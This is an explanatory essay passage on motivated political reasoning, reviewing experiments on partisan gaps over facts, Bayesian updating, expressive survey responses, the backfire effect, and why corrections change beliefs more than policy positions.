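The essays in Liu and Ditto's experiment gave people new moral arguments. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether it is enough to remind people of the values they already hold. In January 2020 they ran a preregistered online experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses in advance, with a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans. It covered six topics, each with a value statement and a factual statement. Expressed as questions, they were roughly these:

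| Topic | Value | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Migration | Should people be free to move between countries? | Do all countries gain economically from free movement of workers? |
| Animal welfare | Is it wrong to eat animals? | Do animals feel less pain than humans? |
| Gender equality | Should policy aim at gender equality? | Is discrimination the main reason women earn less than men? |
| Abortion | Should abortion be legal? | Do women suffer more distress after an abortion than after a miscarriage? |
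| Prostitution | Should prostitution be illegal? | Do liberal prostitution laws make human trafficking easier? |
| Same-sex marriage | Should gay couples have the same rights as heterosexual couples? | Are societies happier where same-sex marriage is legal? |

In the main comparison, 375 people rated only the factual statements, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another 385 said how far they agreed with the value statements before rating the same factual statements. Neither group received information about the topics. Barron and colleagues then scored the factual answers so that higher scores meant more support for the position usually held on the left.

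Overall, the two groups gave almost the same factual answers, but a difference appeared when the researchers divided each group into left and right. Among people who rated only the facts, the left's average was 0.27 points higher than the right's. Among those who had thought about their values first, the gap was 0.47. The value questions had widened the gap by 0.20 points, or about three-quarters of its original size, with a plausible range of roughly 0.07 to 0.33. They lowered the right's average by 0.12 points and raised the left's by 0.08. A shift of this size would occur if about one answer in eight on the right and one in thirteen on the left moved by a single step.

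The effect is small on a five-point scale, but it came from answering six short questions. When Barron and colleagues compared people who had voted for Clinton and for Trump in 2016, the gap roughly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.62. The voting records had been collected separately, so this result does not depend on the left–right scale, which people filled in at the end and which the value questions might have influenced. The hypothesis that the gap would widen was preregistered, but the exact statistical test was not.

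The experiment also tested whether the chance to keep money would distort beliefs. For each of six topics, most participants were asked to divide $3 between themselves and a related charity, and one of the six decisions took effect. Most of them learned of this only after giving their answers, but 377 saw the donation decision on the same screen as the questions. These 377 could have justified keeping the money by playing down the cause, for instance by deciding that discrimination has little to do with women's pay. On average, though, their values, beliefs and donations were much the same as those of people who had answered without knowing about the money.

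Barron and colleagues conclude that values are a stronger motive than money. Their comparison is a weak test of this because the sums were small and many people gave less than a dollar anyway, so they may have had little guilt to explain away. Some people might also have played down the cause to save money while others played it up to feel good about giving, which would leave the average unchanged.

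Another 363 people made no donation decision themselves, but were told that another participant would see their answers before deciding whether to donate. This gave them a reason to exaggerate. Their left–right gap was only 0.005 points wider than that of people who had answered the value questions without an audience. However, the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with a widening of up to about 0.15 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large as that of thinking about values.

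The experiment measures the effect of making values more prominent. It cannot isolate the effect of holding them, because it changed nobody's values, and people who saw only the factual statements may already have fitted their answers to their values. The value questions also reminded people of political disputes, so they may have moved towards what their party believes rather than what their own principles favour. Barron and colleagues lean towards conformity with the group, because the overall spread of answers did not grow. But a gap of half a point between left and right adds very little to the overall spread on a five-point scale, and people on the two sides already hold different values, so either process could have produced the result.

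Barron and colleagues also cannot tell whether people adjusted their beliefs because they wanted their values to be justified, or whether thinking about a value brought supporting facts to mind. They did not pay participants for accurate answers, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. They chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus, because people should find it easier to believe what suits them when they do not expect to be proved wrong. The effect could be weaker for questions with a settled answer. Thinking about values also had no substantial effect on how much people donated.

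Talking about values need not widen disagreements about facts. Barron and colleagues cite an experiment by Michèle Belot and Guglielmo Briscese (2022) on abortion, guns and immigration. It suggests that when opponents learn that they share basic values, such as support for human rights, their beliefs can move closer together.

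## Whether partisan gaps over facts show bias

In Barron and colleagues' experiment, asking a few questions about values widened the gap between left and right over facts. But most of that gap existed before anybody mentioned values, and motivated reasoning is only one possible explanation for it. Republicans and Democrats may reason equally well but start with different beliefs and trust different sources. They may also agree more than their answers suggest, because some people give survey answers that show loyalty instead of what they believe (expressive responding).

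Better evidence should help settle a factual dispute when people sincerely hold different beliefs and both sides trust the source. It won't change the response of someone who already knows the answer and chooses not to give it.

### How reasonable people can move apart

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a person should revise a belief on receiving new evidence. It is easiest to follow in odds, where 1 to 1 means 50 per cent and 3 to 1 means 75 per cent:

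Odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose Fay and Greg both think it 50 per cent likely that a minimum-wage rise has cost jobs in their state, and a newspaper then reports that it has. Fay thinks the paper would report this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so her odds become 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. Greg thinks the paper usually gets the economy wrong and puts the two probabilities at 0.3 and 0.6, so his odds become 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. Both applied Bayes' rule to the same report, and they now differ by 49 points even though neither wanted a particular answer.

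Different prior beliefs would not have had this effect without the difference in trust. If both had shared Fay's opinion of the paper but started at 90 and 10 per cent, the report would have moved them to 98 and 33 per cent, narrowing the gap between them from 80 points to about 64.

People can also reasonably come to differ in how much they trust a source. Suppose Greg is now 90 per cent sure that the claim is false and Fay is 90 per cent sure that it is true. Both think the paper is equally likely to be reliable (right nine times in ten) or no better than a coin toss. The paper reports that the claim is true. Greg would expect that report from a reliable paper only 18 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent from a coin toss, so his confidence that the paper is reliable falls from 50 to 26 per cent. Fay's rises to 62. The report still raises Greg's estimate that the claim is true from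 10 to 21 per cent. Guess and Coppock's participants likewise learned from death-penalty studies they rated poorly.

Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, built a fuller model of this process. Two simulated groups disagreed about a topic such as election fraud, one thinking claims of fraud 80 per cent likely to be true on average and the other 20 per cent. They started with the same opinion of an authority, which then debunked five of the claims. After each debunking, the simulated observers considered whether the authority acted because the claim was false or because it wanted to damage the people making it. If the groups began unsure about fraud and confident that the authority was honest and impartial, they converged. If they began sure of their views on fraud and unsure about the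 authority, they stayed apart and often came to disagree about the authority as well, which then made them disagree about new topics it addressed. Across 243 pairs of groups, lasting disagreement was the more common result.

A simulation can show that sensible people might end up divided over facts, but not that real partisans got there sensibly, because their trust may itself be biased. Burdea, Minozzi and Woon, whose work *Fact Polarization* summarises, asked Americans to estimate how many of 100 Republicans and how many of 100 Democrats had correctly judged a series of factual statements. The two parties had done equally well on these statements in earlier testing, but participants thought their own side about 9 points more accurate. Dislike of the other party was the best predictor of this error, and there was little consistent sign that the error came from knowing less about the other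 side. Because the study did not manipulate dislike, thinking opponents ignorant may have caused the dislike rather than the reverse. Either way, someone who correctly applies Bayes' rule to such estimates will still get a partisan answer.

### Why many experiments cannot tell motive from prior belief

In a common experiment, researchers show everyone the same study and vary only its conclusion, or show everyone the same claim and vary which party makes it. If Republicans rate the study more highly when it favours Republicans, the researchers infer that partisan motives influenced the rating. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that such designs often cannot support this inference. Changing the conclusion changes both whether Republicans like it and whether it agrees with what they already believed, and even someone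 who wanted only the truth would take their existing beliefs into account. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) raised a similar objection to research on climate change opinions, where people who reject a finding may be trying to be accurate but find its source less credible.

The problem can be worse than a flaw in particular experiments, as the political scientist Andrew Little has shown. His *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that, under one natural way of modelling motives, every motivated reasoner responds to information exactly as some unmotivated reasoner with different priors would. Suppose that Hana's evidence leaves her at 1 to 1 on some claim, but she wants it to be true and the wish triples her odds. Ivan has no wish either way and starts at 3 to 1. A report that is twice as likely if the claim is true takes both of them to 6 to 1,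 and one that is half as likely takes both to 1.5 to 1. Their odds will match after any sequence of reports, so a researcher who watches only how they respond to information cannot tell which of them is biased. For the same reason, showing that a Bayesian could have answered as Hana did is no evidence that she is unbiased.

### Experiments that try to isolate the motive

One solution is to use a message from which a person without a motive would learn nothing about the source's reliability. Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020) did this with about 1,000 Americans and nine politically charged topics, including crime under Barack Obama, racial discrimination in hiring, and the effect of gun laws on homicide. Participants answered each question with the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was above or below their number.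 The message came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong, and participants had to say how likely it was to have come from True News.

Participants had said that "above" and "below" were equally likely to be true, so neither message was evidence about the source, regardless of their prior beliefs or confidence. Yet they rated a message that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true news than one that did not. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans, and it reappeared in a preregistered replication a year later. Ratings on politically neutral topics fell in between. Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them.

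The experiment avoids Little's problem because it starts from each person's own estimate. A constant wish like Hana's would already have shifted her first estimate, so the message would still have given her no information and she would have shown no gap. The motive that Thaler detected must therefore act on new information as it arrives.

The effect is not large. If ratings centred on 50 per cent, a 9-point gap would mean that people treated a welcome message as though it came with extra evidence worth a ratio of about 1.2, well below the 4.5 that Fay gave her newspaper. The effect also seems to depend on the subject. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* applies the same method to other kinds of question and finds that people do not lean towards a belief merely because it would be pleasant.

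Thaler's messages are unlike what people read in a newspaper. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information. They used the fact that a Bayesian should end up with the same beliefs after learning A and then B as after learning B and then A. They recruited 1,500 Americans and chose six state ballot propositions, such as a Colorado measure on ranked-choice voting, that had politicians from both parties on each side. They could therefore truthfully show participants either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short reason to vote for or against the measure. If partisans screen reasons according to their party's position, the endorsement should have more influence on those who see it before the reason.

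The usual signs of bias all appeared. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 points compared with one from the other party, more than twice the effect of a favourable reason. Participants also rated reasons that matched their initial view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. But the endorsement mattered no more when it came first. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller in that position, and the data rule out an increase of more than about a point. Participants were probably treating their party's endorsement as information about whether the measure was good.

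In a second experiment, with another 1,500 people, Little and Nunnari showed no endorsements. They randomly assigned each participant to write an argument for or against a proposition, with a bonus if the research team found it persuasive. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and the others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued in favour ended up about 7 points more likely to vote for the proposition than people who argued against. The gap was about 12 points among those who knew their side from the start, whose views began to separate while they were still reading. This early separation accounted for roughly half of the difference between the two gaps, although Little and Nunnari had not planned that analysis in advance.

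These experiments used measures that most people had no strong feelings about, because the design would not work on issues like abortion or immigration. That may be why Little and Nunnari found no partisan motive where Thaler did. Their method would also miss a motive that had shaped people's beliefs before the experiment. Still, the contrast suggests that having a side to defend can matter more than belonging to a party.

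Another approach is to create a motive in the laboratory. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), participants guessed which of two urns a computer had drawn a ball from. The urns could have been on either of two carts with different mixtures of colours, so a purple ball could point to one urn if it came from the first cart and to the other if it came from the second. In some rounds participants earned more if the computer had picked urn X, but this raised their stated belief in urn X by only 1.7 points on average. More than 60 per cent had been weighing up both carts, as Bayes' rule requires, and their belief rose by about half a point. About 17 per cent had been settling on whichever cart best fitted the ball, and their belief rose by 8.4 points. Someone who commits to one explanation can jump to the other, which changes their belief more than slightly shifting the balance between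 the two. The task was far removed from politics, but participants with more extreme opinions about the economy were also more likely to settle on one cart.

Evidence that leaves little room for a second explanation seems to limit partisan bias. A survey happened to be under way in Britain when a video emerged in the Partygate scandal, which concerned gatherings in government buildings during the Covid lockdowns. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, found that even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower after the video's release.

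### Whether skill with numbers makes bias worse

To test whether good reasoners are better at defending what they want to believe, Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues ran an experiment they called "motivated numeracy" with about 1,100 American adults. Participants took a test of their ability with numbers and then read a table of results. For some, the table showed whether a skin cream had helped a rash. For others, the same numbers showed what had happened to crime in cities that did or did not ban carrying concealed handguns:

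| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

In this table, cities without a ban did better, although the large number in the corner makes the ban look effective. Crime fell in 84 per cent of cities without a ban and 75 per cent of those with one. Other participants saw the column headings swapped, which reversed the conclusion.

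People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Partisans were more likely to give the correct answer when it was welcome, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people work through the figures when the obvious reading is unwelcome and otherwise stop early.

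Participants only had to say what the table showed, so their opinions of gun control should not have affected their answers. However, people have an innocent reason to check their working when a result surprises them, and a highly numerate opponent of gun control who glanced at this table and saw a success for the ban would have been surprised. The experiment therefore shows that people's politics affects how carefully they read, but not whether they read selectively to protect a belief.

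The claim that numerical skill increases bias has not held up well. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) repeated the experiment and again found that people did better when the answer suited them, but they did not find that the highly numerate were more biased. When they made participants consider both interpretations before choosing, the highly numerate were more likely than others to pick the correct but unwelcome one. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) also did not find that numeracy increased the bias. Tappin (2018) called the evidence "relatively undiagnostic" in a doctoral thesis that included a series of studies on the question.

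*Bayesian or biased* used a stricter standard, comparing people's final beliefs with those an unbiased Bayesian would have reached. It found little evidence that analytic thinking magnifies political bias, and people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026) reports that people with higher cognitive ability are generally better at telling true news from false, even when the truth contradicts their own position, but that on some of the more complex topics higher ability is associated with more motivated judgement. Kahan's finding may therefore hold for some difficult subjects, though in general ability seems to help people judge accurately.

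### Answers that express loyalty

All of these experiments rely on people saying what they believe. In one survey, researchers showed almost 700 Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Trump's supporters were seven times as likely as Hillary Clinton's voters to choose the half-empty one, which was Trump's. Among Trump supporters with college degrees, 26 per cent chose it. In *Disagreement or Badmouthing*, the philosopher Michael Hannon uses this case to argue that much apparent disagreement about politics is insincere, and that many such answers are a way of cheering for one's own team or jeering at the other.

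Hannon's main evidence comes from experiments that paid people to be accurate. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked partisans politically charged factual questions and found that small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by at least 60 per cent. When they also offered a smaller sum for admitting ignorance, the gap shrank by 80 to 100 per cent. Markus Prior and colleagues (2015) asked about the state of the economy, where supporters of the president's party usually give rosier answers, and found that payment significantly reduced the difference. Hannon argues that a few cents should not change what anyone believes about unemployment, so the unpaid answers cannot have been wholly sincere. He thinks some partisans know the truth but give the answer that flatters their party, while others do not know and guess in their party's favour.

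The effect of paying people to answer "don't know" is harder to interpret than Hannon allows. Someone who thinks it 55 per cent likely that unemployment rose will probably say it rose when nothing is at stake, but take the sure money for "don't know" when it is available. The first answer came from a weak belief that the survey recorded as a strong one, and the person was not just expressing loyalty to their party. Another worry, which Hannon credits to Neil Levy and Robert Ross, is that people may earn the money by giving the answer they think the researchers count as right, without believing it. Hannon replies that some questions in these studies favoured one party and some the other, and that often there was no obvious mainstream answer.

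Hannon also cites a survey by David Dunning and Peter Enns (2014), in which over a quarter of liberals agreed both that Obama's policies had already produced a strong economic revival and that earlier Republican laws had made a strong recovery impossible. Cheering for their own side would explain this, since both statements favour Democrats, but so would answering each question quickly without comparing the two. Hannon claims only that surveys exaggerate political disagreements, not that the disagreements are mostly insincere.

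More recent experiments suggest that payment narrows partisan gaps less when people have to judge something new. Researchers at Linköping University asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to rate true and false messages about politics, society and science that they had not seen before, and offered up to $1.50 for each accurate rating. Between 66 and 78 per cent of the partisan difference remained, and some people gave up more than $7 by keeping to their side's answers. At that rate, a 20-point gap would shrink to 13 to 16 points, compared with at most 8 under Bullock and colleagues' payments for correct answers.

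The two results are compatible if the questions differ in whether people already know the answers. Payment can persuade people to report an answer they know, or to admit that they have none, but people meeting a claim for the first time still have to rely on what seems plausible and whom they trust. Payment also doesn't distinguish motive from prior belief. Greg would sincerely report 33 per cent whether or not anyone paid him, and so would someone who had reached the same figure by wishful thinking.

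### Which explanation fits which gap

Expressive responding is most convincing as an explanation when people can see the answer or have a fair idea of it, and lose nothing by answering wrongly, as with the crowd photographs and some questions about the economy. It probably accounts for much of what opinion polls report as disagreement about basic facts, but it is a poor explanation of why people believe false news that suits them.

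When people cannot check a claim themselves, the best starting assumption is that partisans disagree about it because their prior beliefs and trust differ. These differences explain why partisans follow endorsements and mark down unwelcome studies, and Little and Nunnari's first experiment found both habits without any sign of a motive. However, the case for this explanation is weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on nobody having been able to rule it out. Dislike of the other party may also distort whom people trust, in which case they are reasoning soundly from distorted trust.

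The evidence for motivated reasoning is strongest on questions that already divide the parties, where Thaler measured a consistent but moderate tilt, and among people who have a position to defend. Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists are therefore more prone to it than ordinary voters, who spend less time arguing, though they tested only members of the public. Their participants were randomly assigned a side on a measure not tied to a party, and minutes later the side they had been given changed what they concluded from the same few paragraphs.

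## Why information often changes beliefs but not positions

A correct figure can change someone's position on a policy only if they receive it, believe it, see it as relevant to the policy, and consider it important enough to outweigh their reasons for taking the other side.

If people refuse to believe good evidence, even a purely factual dispute like Anna and Ben's will be hard to end. But if they believe it and keep their positions, the fact they were arguing about may never have been what divided them.

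### The backfire effect

For much of the 2010s, the popular explanation was an extreme form of disbelief, in which a correction makes people more certain of their mistake. This idea came from *When Corrections Fail* by Nyhan and Reifler (2010), which reported experiments with students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. The speech's wording could leave the impression that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion. For some students, the article also described the Duelfer Report, an official investigation that had found neither stockpiles nor an active weapons programme.

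Among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22 per cent of those who read the uncorrected article agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 13 per cent of those who read the correction. Among the 33 conservatives, 32 per cent agreed without the correction and 64 per cent agreed with it. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people think up objections to unwelcome information, sometimes so vigorously that they end up with more arguments for their view than they had before.

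Nyhan and Reifler's later experiments, with 197 students in spring 2006, gave mixed results. A correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also seemed to backfire. Among conservatives, 36 per cent of those who had not seen the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67 per cent of those who had. But when they repeated the weapons experiment with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction. A correction to the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and moderates but had no clear effect on liberals, whom the researchers had expected to believe the claim.

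The study also divided only 33 conservatives between two versions of an article, so a 32-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of roughly 32 points.

Wood and Porter (2016) then looked for the effect on a larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, choosing polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found no case of it. People's responses still depended on their ideology on about 80 per cent of those issues, as Nyhan, Porter and colleagues note in *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* But people who disliked a correction generally moved less towards the facts than others did, and did not move away from them.

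Corrections also changed beliefs during a bitter election. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments run with 17,681 participants during the last two months of the 2020 American presidential campaign. The experiments used 21 false claims then circulating and the real corrections from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Seeing a false claim raised belief in it by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing the correction as well lowered belief by 10.5 points. No correction backfired. Corrections of false claims that suited Democrats moved Democrats further than Republicans, although motivated reasoning would predict the opposite.

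Nyhan has since argued that backfire is extremely rare. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he notes that two of the five experiments he and Reifler published showed it, and that journalists turned this into a general rule that facts make people hold their beliefs more strongly.

### Corrections that do not arrive or do not last

It is strange that false beliefs last so long if corrections usually work. In a 2015 poll that Nyhan cites, 42 per cent of Americans still thought American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

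Part of the explanation is that experimenters show people corrections they would rarely see in ordinary life. Before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. If those fact-checks lowered belief by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, as the corrections tested by Coppock and colleagues did, the average belief of all the articles' readers would fall by about 0.3 points, too little for any opinion poll to detect.

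The effects of corrections also fade. In the 2020 experiments, about 66 per cent of the original effect remained after a week, and about half after more than two weeks. Politicians and sympathetic media may also go on repeating the false claim. Few corrections are as definitive or widely reported as Barack Obama's release of his full birth certificate in April 2011. More Americans then accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level.

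These losses explain much of why myths persist, but they cannot explain why people keep their positions right after reading and believing a correction.

### Believing the correction and keeping the candidate

In his speech to the 2016 Republican convention, Donald Trump described an America suffering from rising crime. That September, Nyhan and colleagues tested a fact-check of this claim on two samples, of about 1,200 and 3,000 people. Some participants read a news article with Trump's claim alone, and others read the same article with official figures showing that violent crime had fallen sharply since the early 1990s. In two further versions, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the figures, and in one of them he also suggested that the FBI was politically biased.

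On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a greater perceived rise in crime, Trump's supporters in the smaller sample averaged 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it. Manafort's objections weakened the effect, but the average still fell to about 3.6. Supporters who saw the correction believed the figures to some extent but disliked them. Compared with supporters who had read only Trump's claim, they rated the corrected article as less fair and less accurate, and some also trusted federal crime statistics less.

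None of this measurably changed what Trump's supporters thought of him, although in the larger sample their rating of him fell by about 0.2 on a five-point scale. The data are consistent with anything from no change to a fall of nearly half a point. In a second experiment, on the night of the first presidential debate, the researchers corrected Trump's suggestion that Michigan and Ohio were losing large numbers of jobs. His supporters again changed their beliefs. Five days later they were less likely to say that he had won the debate, but just as likely to plan to vote for him.

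Coppock and colleagues found the same in 2020 with many more people. The corrections changed factual beliefs by 10.5 points but changed feelings towards the politicians and groups involved by less than a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale.

One exaggerated claim may understandably count for little when people choose a candidate. A voter may support Trump because of judges, taxes or immigration, or may assume that all politicians exaggerate. Such a voter can accept the correct crime rate and still consider it irrelevant to their vote. Choosing a candidate differs from taking a position on a policy, but policy positions can also survive a correction when people hold them for reasons it doesn't affect.

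### Facts that do not bear on the position

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey, described on the political science website Good Authority, they put the share at 28 per cent when it was 12. People who guess high also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect the correct figure to reassure them.

Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) tested this in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, using four surveys of non-Hispanic Americans between 2006 and 2010. Some participants only guessed the share of immigrants. Others learned the Census Bureau's estimate, either after guessing or without guessing first. The researchers then asked whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot).

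The early results conflicted. In 2006, people who learned the true figure after guessing averaged 3.74, against 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to make them more restrictive. In 2008, people who received the figure without guessing first averaged 3.53, against 3.83 for the guessers. Two more surveys in 2010, with 1,863 participants in total, compared both ways of giving the information. In the combined data, people who received the figure were 0.10 points more restrictive than those who only guessed, a difference that could be due to chance. The correction did not have a clearly different effect on people who had guessed far too high, and telling people how many immigrants lived in their own postal district also changed nothing.

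In the published version of the paper, which covers seven experiments over 11 years, correct information reduced people's estimates of the immigrant population but did little to change their attitudes. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that people overestimate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way round, as is usually assumed. If so, correcting the estimate leaves the dislike in place. Another possible explanation is that people worry about the effects of immigration on wages, crime or culture, which a correct population figure doesn't address.

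A correction can also be too narrow to change the belief that supports a position. Kari Lake, the Republican who lost Arizona's 2022 election for governor, and her allies claimed that ballot problems in Maricopa County were part of a plot against conservative voters. Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, had about half of 2,896 Americans read a fact-check of this claim and the rest read an article about birdwatching. Readers of the fact-check were less likely to believe the claim and less likely to think that Lake's opponent had won by fraud. But the fact-check did not measurably change their confidence in the 2020 and 2022 national elections or their estimates of how common fraud was.

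People who change a belief but keep their position are not necessarily being stubborn. If someone suspects fraud all over the country, learning that one accusation in one county was false is only weak evidence about the rest. A less innocent way to keep a position is to shift the blame. Carey and colleagues cite research by Martin Bisgaard (2019) in which partisans accepted new information about the economy but changed their minds about who deserved credit or blame for it. A supporter of the president's party who learns that the economy is doing badly can blame the previous government, and then the news gives them no reason to change their vote.

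### Facts that do not weigh enough

A person can fully believe a relevant fact without changing their position. Suppose Julia uses the same formula as the people in the minimum-wage example, but gives a lost job a weight of 25. If she expects the rise to eliminate 10,000 jobs, her score is 100 − 250 = −150. If a new study convinces her that only 5,000 jobs will be lost, her score becomes 100 − 125 = −25, so she still opposes the rise. She would change sides only if she expected fewer than 4,000 losses.

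The table shows what happens to Clara, Dan and Julia when they all accept the same new estimate, having started at 10,000.

| Person | Weight on jobs | Score at 10,000 losses | Score at 5,000 losses | Score at 15,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 8 | +20 | +60 | −20 |
| Dan | 15 | −50 | +25 | −125 |
| Julia | 25 | −150 | −25 | −275 |

If the estimate falls to 5,000, all three become more favourable, but only Dan changes sides. In general, only people whose weight on jobs is between 10 and 20 switch to support. Those below 10 already supported the rise, and those above 20 still oppose it. A poll that asks only whether people are for or against would miss Julia's 125-point shift, and a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" might record it as a single step. Some studies that found information "did not change attitudes" may therefore have missed real movement, though Hopkins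 and colleagues and several others used scales with five or more points.

The table also shows that accurate information can drive people further apart even when everyone accepts it. At 10,000 job losses, Clara and Julia are 170 points apart. Learning that the true figure is 5,000 would halve the gap, but learning that it is 15,000 would widen it to 255, because each extra job lost matters three times as much to Julia as to Clara. At 15,000, both would now oppose the rise, but they would disagree more than before about how bad it is.

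### Adjusting the value instead of the position

Julia's weight stayed fixed while her estimate changed. A person who wants to keep opposing the rise could change the weight instead. If the rise cost 3,000 jobs, Julia's score would be +25 and she ought to support it, unless she decided that a lost job counted for more than 33 pay rises. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* similarly describes people giving unwelcome information less weight in a decision when they find it hard to refute.

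Some results in *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans*, a 2024 experiment by the political scientist Roderik Rekker, show information failing to change people's positions. Rekker asked people about policies and also about their ideals, such as how certain scientists should be that humans are causing climate change before the government takes expensive action. The typical Republican said about 75 per cent. Another group first learned that climate scientists are more than 99 per cent certain, which is well above that threshold. Republicans in that group did not become more supportive of climate policy, and there was weak evidence that they became less supportive. Many of them also set the required level of certainty higher.

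Democratic and Republican voters both overestimated how much of the federal budget goes to the armed forces, Democrats by more. After learning that the true share was 11 per cent, Democrats typically gave an ideal share slightly below it and Republicans one slightly above it. Their ideals were now closer together, but Democrats still wanted to spend less and Republicans more. Rekker interprets this as people changing their ideals to fit positions they already held.

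A simpler explanation is that people asked for a number tend to stay near the last one they saw. Somebody who has just read "11 per cent" may write 9 or 13, and somebody who required 75 per cent certainty may raise that figure after reading "99 per cent". Neither has to be protecting a position. Rekker accepts that people use facts as anchors in this way, and treats the movement in ideals as evidence that participants had taken in the information. If anchoring explains these changes, the convergence of ideals on defence is weak evidence that the two parties came to want more similar things, and the rise in required certainty is weak evidence of rationalisation.

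Typical Democrats and typical Republicans both wanted a smaller income gap between rich and poor than they thought existed. But Republicans generally did not see this as a reason for the government to redistribute money, which seems to be why learning that the gap was larger than they had believed did not change their position.

Rekker also wanted to know whether factual polarisation increases the other kinds. Correcting people is a poor test of that because they may resist, so he asked another group for their factual beliefs before their policy positions, hoping to bring the beliefs to mind without challenging them. This made Democrats more opposed to defence spending and increased the difference in their feelings towards its supporters and its opponents by about 10 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect makes sense because they were thinking about a defence budget much larger than the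 real one. But the gap between the parties' policy positions did not widen significantly on any issue, and thinking about their own beliefs first seemed to reduce people's hostility over climate change. With so many comparisons, one or two effects could have arisen by chance. The experiment gives only a little support to the idea that disagreeing about facts makes people disagree more about policy or dislike each other more.

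### When information moves positions

Positions do sometimes change. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues that information usually moves people a little towards the view it supports, and that people on opposite sides move by similar amounts. This fits the corrections experiments better than the idea that corrections backfire or the idea that people don't move at all. Information can therefore change a country's average opinion while leaving opposing sides as far apart as before. For example, Americans who were told what share of the federal budget goes to science became more supportive of science spending, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans stayed the same.

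Information noticeably shifts people's positions mainly when it concerns a fact those positions rest on. Rekker's review of earlier work includes two experiments in which Americans became more favourable to foreign aid after learning how much of the budget it takes up. People asked whether to raise or cut spending compare the amount they want with the amount they think the country spends now, so a mistake about current spending directly affects their answer. The effect is unreliable, though, since a similar experiment on welfare spending found no change in opinion.

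Immigration research points the same way. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants*, gave half their American participants five statistics on the number and characteristics of immigrants. Attitudes to legal immigrants improved, and the improvement was still there a month later. It was largest among Republicans and others who had begun with more negative views, so this kind of change narrows disagreement. According to *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, most such experiments have found little effect, and the one exception it names is by Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth (2020). They told people about research finding that immigration had not harmed local workers, which addresses a common reason for opposing it. Similarly, Stantcheva's tax video explaining who gains and loses changed opinions, while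 the one explaining economic costs did not. A Danish experiment is a reason for caution, however, because neither information about the number of immigrants nor information about their characteristics changed attitudes.

Learning many facts may also change positions when learning a single fact does not. People who know more about politics are often more polarised, and many researchers have taken this to mean that partisans use knowledge to defend their side. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (Stagnaro and Amsalem, 2025) tested whether the knowledge itself causes the polarisation by giving people an incentive to learn a variety of facts about gun control. Participants moved towards more moderate positions, and *Bridging Political Debates* (Aharon, 2025) reports that the change lasted at least a month. Gun control is among the most partisan American issues, so this is strong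 evidence against the view that learning facts generally hardens opinion.

The design removed several of the usual obstacles. Participants had a reason to pay attention, and they learned some facts that suited each side, so no one had to treat the lesson as an attack. The variety of facts also made it more likely that at least one would bear on each person's reasons. Few people outside an experiment receive an incentive to study the other side's evidence, so the result is better evidence of the effect facts can have than of their usual effect.

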